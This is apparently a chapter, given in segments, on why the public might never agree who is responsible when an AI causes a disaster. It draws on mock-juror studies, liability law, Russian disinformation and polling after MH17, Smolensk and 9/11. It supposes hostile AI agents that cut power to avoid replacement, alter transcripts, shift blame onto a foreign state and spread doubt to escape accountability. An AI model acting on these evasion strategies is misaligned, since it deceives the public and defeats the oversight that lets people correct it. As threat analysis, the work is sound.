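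In the fourth version, a person who carried out an AI's order to hack got far more blame than the AI that gave it. If workers expect others to judge them this way, they have a selfish reason to refuse harmful orders from an AI, even if they have no opinion about its aims.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money. So these participants could blame a company without excusing its AI, though they blamed the user less.

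Courts and newspapers often ask how blame should be divided. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror read two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the deployer (the company that had put the AI into service). They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and divided the fault again without it.

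Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69, or 36 per cent, gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One juror assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI system that had deleted data "without checking with anyone first", and thought its deployer deserved no separate blame. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more likely to give the AI a large share of the fault, with correlations of 0.12 for the ability to plan and 0.11 for the ability to feel. That gives little support to the idea that people blame machines because they imagine minds in them.

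In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors each first gave 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer (the company that ran the AI), 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, one juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another spread it in proportion among the other parties, leaving the victim with 12 per cent, the deployer with 47 and the user with 41. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, but cut the deployer's from 40 to 30.

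In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI (73 per cent), the deployer did not take over all of the AI's share of the blame. This overstates the jurors' leniency towards companies, because it includes jurors who merely raised everyone's share in proportion. By a stricter count, the victim or the user ended up with more blame than scaling would explain, and the deployer with less, in 26 of 95 cases (27 per cent). Some jurors therefore shifted blame onto people, as Elish's crumple zone describes, and a few shifted it onto the victim, but most did not.

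Together the two studies suggest that blame moves between the machine and people partly because people are asked to divide it. A juror who assigns the deployer another 10 per cent of the blame has to assign someone else less. A worker deciding whether to go in doesn't have to divide the blame, and can think both that the company was reckless and that the AI is dangerous. Participants in both studies were judging strangers in short stories with undisputed facts, not making that decision themselves.

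### Where the law puts responsibility

From the start, the law rules out blaming the machine, as the mock trial did, so a court has to find a person or a company to hold responsible.

A criminal case against OpenAI would be difficult. In AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo says prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, which he describes as being substantially certain that a crime would occur and going ahead anyway. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to ABC News, but nobody has accused OpenAI of doing that.

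A civil claim is more promising. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but American law does not yet treat an AI agent like an employee. A victim could try to prove that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Some lawyers would prefer strict liability, which makes the company pay for the damage however careful it was. The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues. Hugging Face said in the summer that it would not take legal action for the time being, so no American court had an early chance to rule on liability. Calo expects later defendants to find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack, now that one has happened.

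Under strict liability, a court could decide a case without considering what the AI agents wanted. This is good for victims, who get their money sooner. But a company could also lose the case, pay the damages and go on running a hostile AI, and the court would treat the matter as closed.

### Whether blaming people prevents refusal

Workers who blame the company know whom to refuse, and its employees can resign. The June alert and the emails that executives brushed aside are enough for a worker to conclude that OpenAI's managers were careless. Concluding that the agents were hostile would take far more evidence.

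People who blame AI companies already act on it, on a small scale. Huo (2026) describes in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* how a resignation from Anthropic drew public attention in September, alongside the attack on Hugging Face. Demonstrators had marched through San Francisco on 11 July to demand an end to the race to build more powerful AI. The main break-in at Hugging Face began that same day, but nobody outside knew about it, so the marchers can't have been reacting to it and didn't need a hostile AI to object to the companies. The researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow that the industry had brought the backlash and the protests against data centres on itself by telling everyone how dangerous its products were.

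Employees who object may be dismissed before they can refuse to work. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI dismissed them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Either way, their colleagues have seen three people who criticised the company's safety record lose their jobs. Some may decide to resign, and others to keep quiet.

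Refusal aimed at a company also ends more easily. The company can replace its managers, pay compensation and promise better monitoring. OpenAI has already promised stricter monitoring and more isolated test environments. Workers who were angry about carelessness would then have what they asked for, even if the AI was hostile. Blaming a single employee settles the matter even faster, because the company only has to dismiss that person. Anyone who believed xAI's explanation of the Grok posts had no reason to object to Grok.

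People who blame a foreign state may work harder instead of refusing to work. In the RAND exercise, players who held China responsible for the attack saw it as an act of war. Nobody knows how ordinary workers would react, but people who think their country is under attack often accept longer hours and more danger. Suppose that on the second day of the January blackout, a minister announces that a foreign intelligence service cut the power with a stolen password. The line crews would probably work double shifts. The grid company might give its AI agent more control over the network to defend it against the next attack. If the agent had in fact cut the power to avoid being replaced, its replacement might be delayed because the technicians would have more urgent work.

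A hostile AI that could influence whom people blamed would therefore do better to implicate a foreign government than its own developer.

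## How disinformation keeps the question of responsibility open

A hostile AI could more easily keep people unsure who was responsible than convince them that a particular foreign government was. Investigators might disprove a specific false story, as Kaspersky did when it showed that a header in Olympic Destroyer was forged. Governments and politicians already keep people unsure with *disinformation*, false or misleading claims that somebody spreads on purpose. They can offer too many explanations, discredit the investigators or call genuine evidence fake, without having to prove anything.

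### Many stories at once

*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016) describes how Russian propaganda has changed since the country's 2008 incursion into Georgia. "Firehose" refers to the volume of propaganda from television channels, fake news sites and paid commenters. It is also fast and continuous, and the propagandists don't care whether it is true or even consistent. The inconsistency is surprising because liars who keep changing their story usually get caught. In a talk reported in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul explained that propagandists put out many rival explanations, questions and accusations to see which ones catch on, as they did after the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine.

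Paul argued that this works because people find a claim more believable when they hear it often, when it comes from someone like themselves, and when they hear it first. Once most sources seem unreliable, people also discount the few reliable ones.

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in Salisbury with the nerve agent Novichok, and the British government blamed Russia. King's College London's *Weaponising news* counted 138 separate and contradictory narratives about the case in 735 articles that the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik published over the next four weeks. In some, the nerve agent came from Britain, the United States or Ukraine. In others, Yulia Skripal had brought it into the country herself, or there had been no poisoning at all. A reader needs to find only one of these narratives plausible to start doubting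 the British account.

Other narratives portrayed the investigation as a "witch hunt". The Kremlin's spokesman was milder about the MH17 inquiry, according to DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, saying that Russia could not know how far to trust it without being a full participant. This sort of complaint is effective because it is sometimes fair. The outside researchers who studied the agents behind the Hugging Face attack listed real limits on their own work, and anyone who wanted to dismiss their findings could quote that list.

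Few people outside Russia seem to have believed the alternative stories about the Skripals. YouGov (2018) polled seven European countries about three weeks after the poisoning. In Britain, 75 per cent thought the Russian state was probably or almost certainly responsible, 5 per cent thought it was not, and 19 per cent did not know. In France the figures were 52, 9 and 38 per cent. In both countries, people who didn't accept the accusation were much more likely to be undecided than to reject it. The French may have been less sure just because they were paying less attention, so the poll can't show that RT caused any of the doubt.

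The difference was even clearer in Russia. In Levada Center's *Poisoning the Skripals*, a poll from October 2018, 3 per cent of Russians who knew of the case blamed their own intelligence agencies, but only 28 per cent blamed British intelligence, and 56 per cent answered that "it could have been anyone". By then, Britain had released video of the two main suspects. Volkov (2018) warns that such polls only seem to show Russians accepting the official story. The interviewers came to people's homes, and "it could have been anyone" is a safe thing to tell a stranger. Sincere or not, people who give that answer are not demanding that anybody be punished.

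### Calling real evidence fake

A culprit can also claim that the evidence is fake. The claim becomes more believable as people learn how easy fakes are to make. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage this gives a guilty person. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured that advantage in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

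Each participant learned of a real occasion when one of four politicians, two from each main party, had said something embarrassing or insensitive. In two of the five experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read about them. In the other three, everyone read about them. The researchers then varied the politician's response at random. In four experiments, the politician either said nothing or claimed that the story was fake. One version of this claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another accused political opponents of a smear. The researchers wrote these replies themselves and told participants so at the end.

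Among participants who had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent, and even supporters of the other party became less opposed.

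The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of the four tests, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, found a benefit, and it was for a politician who attacked opponents. The comparison with written reports isn't perfectly even, because a politician caught on video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas one facing a written report only had to say that it was untrue.

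Whether the claims changed what people believed about the scandal is less certain. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. Of those who saw no reply, 44 per cent thought so, compared with 36 and 35 per cent of those who saw the two claims of fakery, who were also more often unsure. Earlier experiments had used a vaguer question and found no clear effect on belief, so some participants may have forgiven the politician without doubting the story. Claiming fakery also won more support than apologising, but it was not clearly better than a plain denial, so liars may have done about as well before deepfakes were known.

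The participants had little at stake, because none of the politicians was still in office. The difference between text and video still makes a hostile AI harder to expose, because nearly all the evidence of an agent's aim is text, such as logs, messages and written reasoning. A camera could film the dark hospitals after the blackout but not the agent's reason for cutting the power. Someone who called the Hugging Face records fake could have correctly pointed out that the agents had altered some of the transcripts.

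### How one report can divide reasonable people

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either side ignoring the facts. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both correctly see that white is ahead. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they leave with opposite opinions about who is the better player.

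People may agree on what investigators reported about an AI but disagree about whether the investigators are honest. Suppose every line crew in a region thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the grid agent is hostile. Investigators then announce that the agent caused the January blackout to avoid being replaced. The northern crews trust the investigators and think they would accuse the agent 90 per cent of the time if it were guilty and 10 per cent of the time if it were not.

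The southern crews think the investigators answer to the grid company. They see an 80 per cent chance that the company would have an innocent agent accused, to cover for its managers. They see only a 60 per cent chance that it would have a guilty agent accused, because it might prefer to hide that it had put a hostile system in charge of the grid.

For the northern crews, the chance that the agent was guilty and the investigators accused it is 20 per cent of 90 per cent, or 18 per cent. The chance that it was innocent and they accused it is 80 per cent of 10 per cent, or 8 per cent. The crews' new estimate of the chance that it was guilty is 18 divided by the total of 26, or about 69 per cent. For the southern crews, the two figures are 12 and 64 per cent, so their new estimate is 12 divided by 76, or about 16 per cent.

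| | Northern crews | Southern crews |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent is hostile, before the report | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an accusation if it is hostile | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of an accusation if it is not | 10% | 80% |
| After a report that accuses the agent | 69% | 16% |
| After a report that clears it | 3% | 33% |

The crews agreed the day before, but now the northern crews think the agent is probably hostile, while the southern crews are a little less worried than they were. The accusation has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the northern crews and 0.75 for the southern crews, and because the southern ratio is below 1, those crews take the accusation as evidence of innocence. More evidence from the same investigators would widen the split. If everyone treated a second accusation as independent of the first, the northern crews would raise their probability that the agent is hostile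 to 95 per cent, and the southern crews would lower theirs to 12 per cent.

Disinformation can work without making people as suspicious as the southern crews. Suppose a campaign convinces the northern crews only that these investigators would accuse the agent 70 per cent of the time whether it was guilty or not. The accusation would be worthless as evidence, and the crews would still put the chance of the agent's guilt at 20 per cent, even though nobody had defended it or named another culprit.

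Because the southern crews distrust the investigators, they would have had to become more suspicious of the agent, at 33 per cent, if the investigators had cleared it. Someone who would have dismissed either report can't use this calculation to defend doing so. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, raises a related objection, that the standard rules of probability cannot justify polarisation that people can predict. If the southern crews knew that any report would lower their estimate, they should have lowered it already. The objection doesn't apply here because their estimate could have risen or fallen, depending on the report. Dorst thinks that predictable polarisation can be rational, but defends this view by giving up some of the standard assumptions.

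Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to several experiments, including a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had ended without disaster. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became more certain that it was not. The supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared mainly about whether the plant contained them, while the opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned this way, only that the results are consistent with it. An AI incident that a company stops in time could divide people in the same way.

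### What an AI could add

An AI could write a different argument for each reader and answer that reader's objections, whereas RT and Sputnik published the same articles for everybody. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports on three experiments in which 17 AI models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with information, but the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate.

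Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI can argue for conspiracy theories as persuasively as against them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, which is not a significant difference. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. In both experiments, people rated the model that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them.

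When told to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o raised belief by just 4.6 points, largely by picking true facts that gave a false impression. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by between 16 and 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14. A hostile AI would not follow an instruction to be truthful when lying suited it better, so these safeguards would help mainly by keeping other models from assisting it.

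However, when the researchers admitted the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. People were also reluctant to spread what they had heard. Arguments for a theory made little difference to how many of them would post in its favour, while arguments against it cut that share by about 24 percentage points. But the correction came within minutes, from the researchers who had arranged the deception. After a real campaign, it would come much later, if at all, and from investigators whom the campaign had already attacked.

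An AI that wanted to escape blame would need to start persuading people before investigators had finished, when few facts were available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested how well an AI can persuade people in that period. They ran one experiment within 11 days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first and 1,042 in the second, already suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest talked to the model about something else.

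A model can make people less sure of a conspiracy theory without making them much surer of the official explanation. In both experiments, the conversations about the conspiracy lowered people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversations, and they worked better than the list of facts. Trust in the official explanation rose by only 5 points in the Kirk experiment and did not measurably rise in the Trump experiment. Almost nothing was known about the motive of Trump's attacker, and the model relied less on facts than models usually do against older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what evidence would change their minds, and recommended reliable sources.

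This is a good outcome if the theory is false, but a hostile AI could use the same approach in the first days after it had acted. "The AI did it on purpose" would sound like a conspiracy theory, and there would be little evidence for it. The AI could truthfully say that the investigation was unfinished and that an error or a human order would explain the facts just as well. A truthful model with no ill intent would probably say the same. People would be right to reserve judgment, given what they knew, and the line crews would go on repairing the grid in the meantime.

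### Covert campaigns about AI itself

RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) predicted that rival countries might spread conspiracy theories about American AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. The operators of one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to draw comic strips about the prices a grid operator paid for generating capacity, and fake accounts on X posted the strips with links to genuine news stories.

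The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against American trade and technology policy. It was linked to a set of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

Most of the campaign's posts got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in Category One of a scale for influence operations, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread to other audiences. The operators took up an existing complaint about electricity. "The debate existed already," OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centres, but it stressed how badly the campaign did, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to exaggerate the threat.

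A disinformation campaign can do damage without convincing many people. RAND notes that false claims about 5G phone masts spreading COVID-19 led to attacks on masts in Britain, which a handful of believers could carry out. Mass refusal to work for a hostile AI would take far more people, so a campaign could prevent it just by leaving most of them undecided.

The Chinese operators could use ChatGPT to write plenty of posts, but it could not get them an audience, which a popular chatbot already has. If such a model were suspected of an attack, many of its users would ask it what had happened, so it could reach them without fake accounts. Models from rival companies could contradict it, which would help people who knew which model to trust. Others would be left with several confident but incompatible explanations, much like RT's readers after Salisbury.

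Even a failed disinformation campaign, once exposed, can help people discredit genuine concerns. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected OpenAI's findings to encourage Republicans and supporters of AI who say that foreigners are meddling in the argument over data centres. Foreigners were meddling, so the charge is partly true, but it can also be used against residents who never saw the Chinese campaign and are worried about their bills. It could also be used against a technician who warned that the AI in a data centre was hostile. The company could cast doubt on the warning, without showing that it was wrong, by reminding people that China had been caught spreading stories about data centres before.

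## Disasters whose publics never agreed on who was responsible

Millions of people did not believe the official findings on the September 11 attacks of 2001, the 2010 air crash near Smolensk that killed Poland's president, or the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, and pollsters have tracked these doubts for years. The argument that people would refuse to work for a hostile AI depends on workers believing that it is hostile once its hostility comes to light, and these disasters suggest that many might not.

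### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile hit a Malaysia Airlines plane flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. The plane came down in eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting government forces, and all 298 people on board died. Before anyone knew it was an airliner, a social media account linked to the separatist commander Igor Girkin announced that the rebels had shot down a Ukrainian military transport plane. The post was close to a confession, and it suggested that whoever fired the missile had mistaken the airliner for an enemy aircraft.

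A Dutch-led international team of investigators took two years to establish where the missile came from. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Reaction JIT to press conference of Russian Ministry of Defense* (2018) summarises its findings. In 2016 the team concluded that a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft system, had fired it from a field in separatist territory, and that the launcher had come from Russia and later returned there. In May 2018 the team traced the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

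The courts took longer. In November 2022 Dutch judges convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in absentia of murder. Moscow called the ruling "scandalous" and said it would not extradite its citizens, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2025). In May 2025 the council of the UN's aviation organisation, ICAO (2025), voted that Russia had broken international air law, its first decision on the substance of a dispute between member states. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths. It also held Russia responsible for the further suffering that its denials and obstruction of the investigations caused the victims' families, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

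None of these rulings ended the dispute. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Moscow considered the European judgment void, according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*. In September 2025 Russia appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In November 2026 the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* that Moscow still wanted to use the case to expose the bias of the investigators and courts that blamed it.

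Most Russians blamed Ukraine from the start. In a Levada Center poll two weeks after the crash, 46 per cent said a Ukrainian missile had brought the plane down and 36 per cent said a Ukrainian military plane had. Only 3 per cent blamed the separatists. Some newspapers added the first two figures and reported that 82 per cent blamed Ukraine's army, but The Week's *Poll* reports that people could give more than one answer. All the respondents lived in Russia's six largest cities, according to RFE/RL's *Majority in Russia believe Malaysian jet shot down by Ukrainians* (2014).

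That August the Levada Center asked people across the country who bore the greatest responsibility for the deaths. Half chose the Ukrainian government, which the list of answers described as "continuing military actions in Eastern Ukraine". Someone could choose that answer while suspecting that the separatists had fired the missile, if they blamed the government for fighting a war under a busy flight path. The poll therefore can't show who people thought had fired it.

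Tyan (2015) reports in *Most Russians Support Tribunal for MH17* that a year after the MH17 crash, 85 per cent of Russians blamed Ukraine, yet most supported an international tribunal. They probably expected it to convict Ukraine. People can sincerely want an independent investigation and still reject its result.

Opinion later shifted, but slowly. By early 2020, 10 per cent of Russians blamed Russia, up from 2 per cent in 2015, according to *Share of Russians Who Believe Their Country Shot Down MH17 Rises Five-Fold* (2020), an article in The Moscow Times. In those five years, investigators identified the missile, the launcher and the brigade. Sixty per cent of Russians still blamed Ukraine, and 26 per cent found the question hard to answer. As in the polls about the Skripal poisoning, some people may have given an answer that was safe to tell a stranger.

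Better evidence might not have helped much. Eurozine's *The technology of negative mobilization* notes that the Russian public disregarded recordings in which fighters discussed the airliner they had shot down. Russians had also heard many other explanations, including one described by Coda Story in which the CIA had filled the plane with bodies and blown it up to discredit Russia.

Other governments acted without waiting for Russians to agree or for investigators to finish. Twelve days after the crash, the European Union agreed on sanctions against Russian banks, arms trade and oil technology. It was already considering sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and the crash overcame the reluctance of several members. Australia has held Russia responsible under international law since May 2018, according to its foreign minister's statement *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*.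 No court had ruled on the matter by then.

### The Smolensk air crash

Investigators found that the Smolensk air crash was an accident, but a large part of the public suspected an attack. On 10 April 2010, a Polish government plane crashed in thick fog as it approached a little-used military airfield in western Russia. The crash killed all 96 people on board, including President Lech Kaczyński, his wife and Poland's military leadership. They were travelling to Katyn to commemorate about 22,000 Polish prisoners whom the Soviet Union had shot in 1940.

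Separate Polish and Russian commissions attributed the 2010 Smolensk plane crash to human error, according to ABC News' *Poland alerts prosecutors to alleged offenses during probe of 2010 plane crash*. The cultural scholar Wejwoda (2026) writes in *Die Smolensker Monatsfeier als Ritual und populistisches Mobilisierungsinstrument* that technical faults and poor organisation made things worse. He also explains that many Poles found an attack plausible because they knew from the Katyn murders, which the Soviet Union denied until 1990, that Moscow was capable of killing their country's elite and lying about it for decades.

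The suspicion became a political cause after the president's twin brother, Jarosław Kaczyński, lost the election to succeed him in July 2010. Jarosław Kaczyński led the conservative party Law and Justice (PiS) and had not used the crash in his campaign. From September he spoke at every monthly commemoration in Warsaw, where supporters attended mass and marched to the presidential palace. The commemorations continued until 2018. In April 2012 he told the crowd it was certain that the dead had been betrayed, whatever the final findings about the cause.

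The polling institute CBOS repeatedly asked Poles whether the president might have died in an attack. The table comes from its *10 rocznica katastrofy pod Smoleńskiem* (2020).

| Might the president have died in an attack? | May 2012 | February 2013 | March 2015 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably yes | 25% | 33% | 31% | 34% |
| Definitely or probably no | 63% | 51% | 51% | 43% |
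| Hard to say | 12% | 16% | 18% | 21% |

The share of people who rejected the idea of an attack fell by 20 points in eight years. The share who thought an attack possible rose by about 10 points, as did the share who couldn't say. Even in 2020, only 10 per cent answered "definitely yes". The wording of the question also matters, because people can think an attack possible but unlikely. When a poll reported by Euronews (2018) asked whether the crash had been a deliberate attack, 26 per cent said yes and 59 per cent called it an accident.

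Belief that an attack was possible depended heavily on party. In 2013, 61 per cent of PiS voters held this view, compared with 14 per cent of supporters of Civic Platform, the party of the prime minister, Donald Tusk. In 2020 the figure was 56 per cent among people who planned to vote for the PiS-backed president, Andrzej Duda, and 5 per cent among supporters of Civic Platform's candidate.

Distrust of Russia divided them much less. In June 2012, according to figures that Wejwoda's article reprints, 91 per cent of PiS voters and 61 per cent of Civic Platform voters thought the Russians were withholding evidence and covering up mistakes by their air traffic controllers. Tusk's supporters could believe that Russia was lying and still rely on the Polish commission. Many PiS supporters believed that Tusk's government was part of the plot, so they could not rely on the Polish commission either.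 They were in much the same position as the line crews who trusted no report from investigators answering to the grid company.

After PiS won the 2015 election, the new defence minister, Antoni Macierewicz, set up a subcommittee to re-examine the crash and later chaired it. In 2020, CBOS found that only 22 per cent of Poles approved of the subcommittee's work and 51 per cent disapproved. Yet since 2016 the share who thought the causes had been fully explained had fallen from 29 to 23 per cent, and the share who thought nothing had really been explained had risen from 30 to 38 per cent. CBOS advises caution with these figures because the pandemic reached Poland during the survey. But they fit the pattern in the table, and they suggest that a second inquiry can weaken people's confidence in the first even if they don't trust the second.

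In 2022 the subcommittee reported that explosions on board had caused the crash. The Moscow Times' *Smolensk Air Crash Due to Onboard Explosions* (2022) describes the subcommittee's language as cautious. The subcommittee wrote of "possibilities" for planting explosives while the plane was being overhauled in Russia, but did not call the crash an assassination. Kaczyński was less cautious and called it "an attack".

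For sixteen years, the Polish state's response to the crash has depended on who won the last election. Tusk returned to power in December 2023, and his government abolished the subcommittee within days. Macierewicz replied that no president, prime minister or defence minister had the right to accept or reject its report, according to Notes from Poland's *Smolensk crash investigation commission abolished by new Polish government* (2023). A 790-page official review then criticised the subcommittee's legality, diligence and spending, and the defence ministry announced 41 notifications to prosecutors, 24 of them about Macierewicz (figures from PAP's *Smolensk subcommission with negative review, says Polish defence minister*). In March 2026 prosecutors were still investigating the crash itself, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland drops parts of Smolensk ‘diplomatic treason’ probe, main case continues*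 (2026).

Smolensk resembles the blackout more closely than MH17 does, because the dispute is over whether an apparent accident was really an attack. Investigators found human error, but doubters suspected a hostile plan. People who had long expected the worst of an AI system, sometimes for good historical reasons, might likewise accuse it of hostility when it had only malfunctioned.

### The September 11 attacks

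Al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington killed nearly 3,000 people, and millions watched them live on television. Osama bin Laden at first denied involvement but claimed responsibility in a 2004 video. That same year, an American commission published a long report on the plot. Despite the plentiful evidence and the confession, the public still did not agree on who was responsible.

WorldPublicOpinion.org's *International Poll* (2008) asked 16,063 people in 17 countries and territories outside the United States who they thought was behind the September 11 attacks. On average, 46 per cent named al-Qaeda, 15 per cent the American government and 7 per cent Israel. About a quarter did not know. A majority named al-Qaeda in only nine of the 17 places, though no majority anywhere named another suspect.

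The answers varied widely by country. Al-Qaeda was named by 77 per cent of Kenyans but only 11 per cent of Jordanians. In Egypt 43 per cent named Israel, and in Turkey 36 per cent named the American government. Some people in countries friendly to the United States also blamed the American government for the attacks, including 23 per cent of Germans, while 64 per cent of Germans named al-Qaeda. Kenyans may have been surer because al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassy in Nairobi in 1998 and killed more than 200 people, most of them Kenyans, although 71 per cent of Nigerians also named al-Qaeda without having had such an experience.

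Better-educated people were only slightly more likely to name al-Qaeda, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Attitudes to the United States made a bigger difference. Among people who thought well of American influence in the world, 59 per cent named al-Qaeda and 7 per cent the American government. Among those who thought badly of it, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent. Beliefs about the attacks could also have shaped these attitudes, since anyone who believed the American government had murdered its own citizens would naturally think badly of it.

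The survey probably understates how many people would have accepted the official account if asked about it directly. Respondents had to name a culprit without a list to choose from, and 56 per cent of Chinese and 57 per cent of Indonesian respondents said they did not know. Many of them had probably never needed an opinion. But when the Pew Research Center asked directly in an earlier survey, most people in Indonesia, Turkey, Egypt and Jordan said they did not believe that Arabs had carried out the attacks. According to Michigan Public's *Arab Skepticism Shifts on Sept. 11 Attacks* (2006), most British Muslims did not believe it either. Bin Laden's videos were already circulating, but his confession could persuade only people who accepted that it was real.

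The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, less than a month after the attacks, with help from governments whose citizens still disagreed about who was responsible when these polls were taken seven years later.

### Nord Stream and the origin of COVID-19

Some cases stay open because investigators haven't finished or can't agree. In September 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. Many Western commentators suspected Russia, while Russia blamed Britain and the United States. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming anyone. German prosecutors came to suspect a group of Ukrainians who had sailed from Germany on a rented yacht, and in November 2025 Italy extradited one of the suspects to Germany. Ukraine's government denies involvement.

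In October 2025, a Polish court refused to hand over a second man to Germany. Its judge argued that if Ukrainians had blown up the pipelines, they had acted in a just war. Tusk, again prime minister, had said that the problem was not that someone had blown up Nord Stream 2 but that anyone had built it. Even if Poland and Germany agreed about who planted the explosives, they would disagree about whether to punish anyone. Germany remained one of Ukraine's largest weapons suppliers while its prosecutors pursued the Ukrainian suspects.

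COVID-19 may have passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan or escaped from a laboratory in the same city. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group reported that most available evidence pointed to animals. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided information it had asked for, including genetic sequences from early patients. As in the case of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, the best evidence was held by people it might embarrass.

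Governments could prepare for another pandemic without settling the origin of COVID-19. They can regulate the wildlife trade in case the virus came from animals and tighten laboratory safety in case it came from a lab. Workers deciding whether to refuse to work for an AI system can't hedge in this way.

### When people agreed quickly

On the morning of 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, in full view and with Japanese markings on their wings. Japan declared war the same day. Congress declared war on Japan on 8 December, with one member voting against, and Gallup found that 97 per cent of Americans approved.

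After Pearl Harbor, Americans agreed about who had attacked them and why, but they kept arguing about who was responsible for the disaster. The army and navy removed their commanders in Hawaii, and a series of inquiries disagreed about how much officials in Washington were to blame. Some writers still accuse President Roosevelt of letting the attack happen. The argument did little to slow the war effort. Similarly, workers could disagree about how much to blame an AI's developer and still refuse to work for the AI, provided they agreed on what had attacked them and why.

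A more recent case compares better with Smolensk because it involved the same country, suspect and two political camps. On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland and Polish forces shot some down. President Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake. In a poll taken on 13 and 14 September, 81.7 per cent of Poles rejected that explanation and 10.6 per cent accepted it, according to Polskie Radio's *Poles reject ‘mistake’ claim on Russian drone incursion* (2025).

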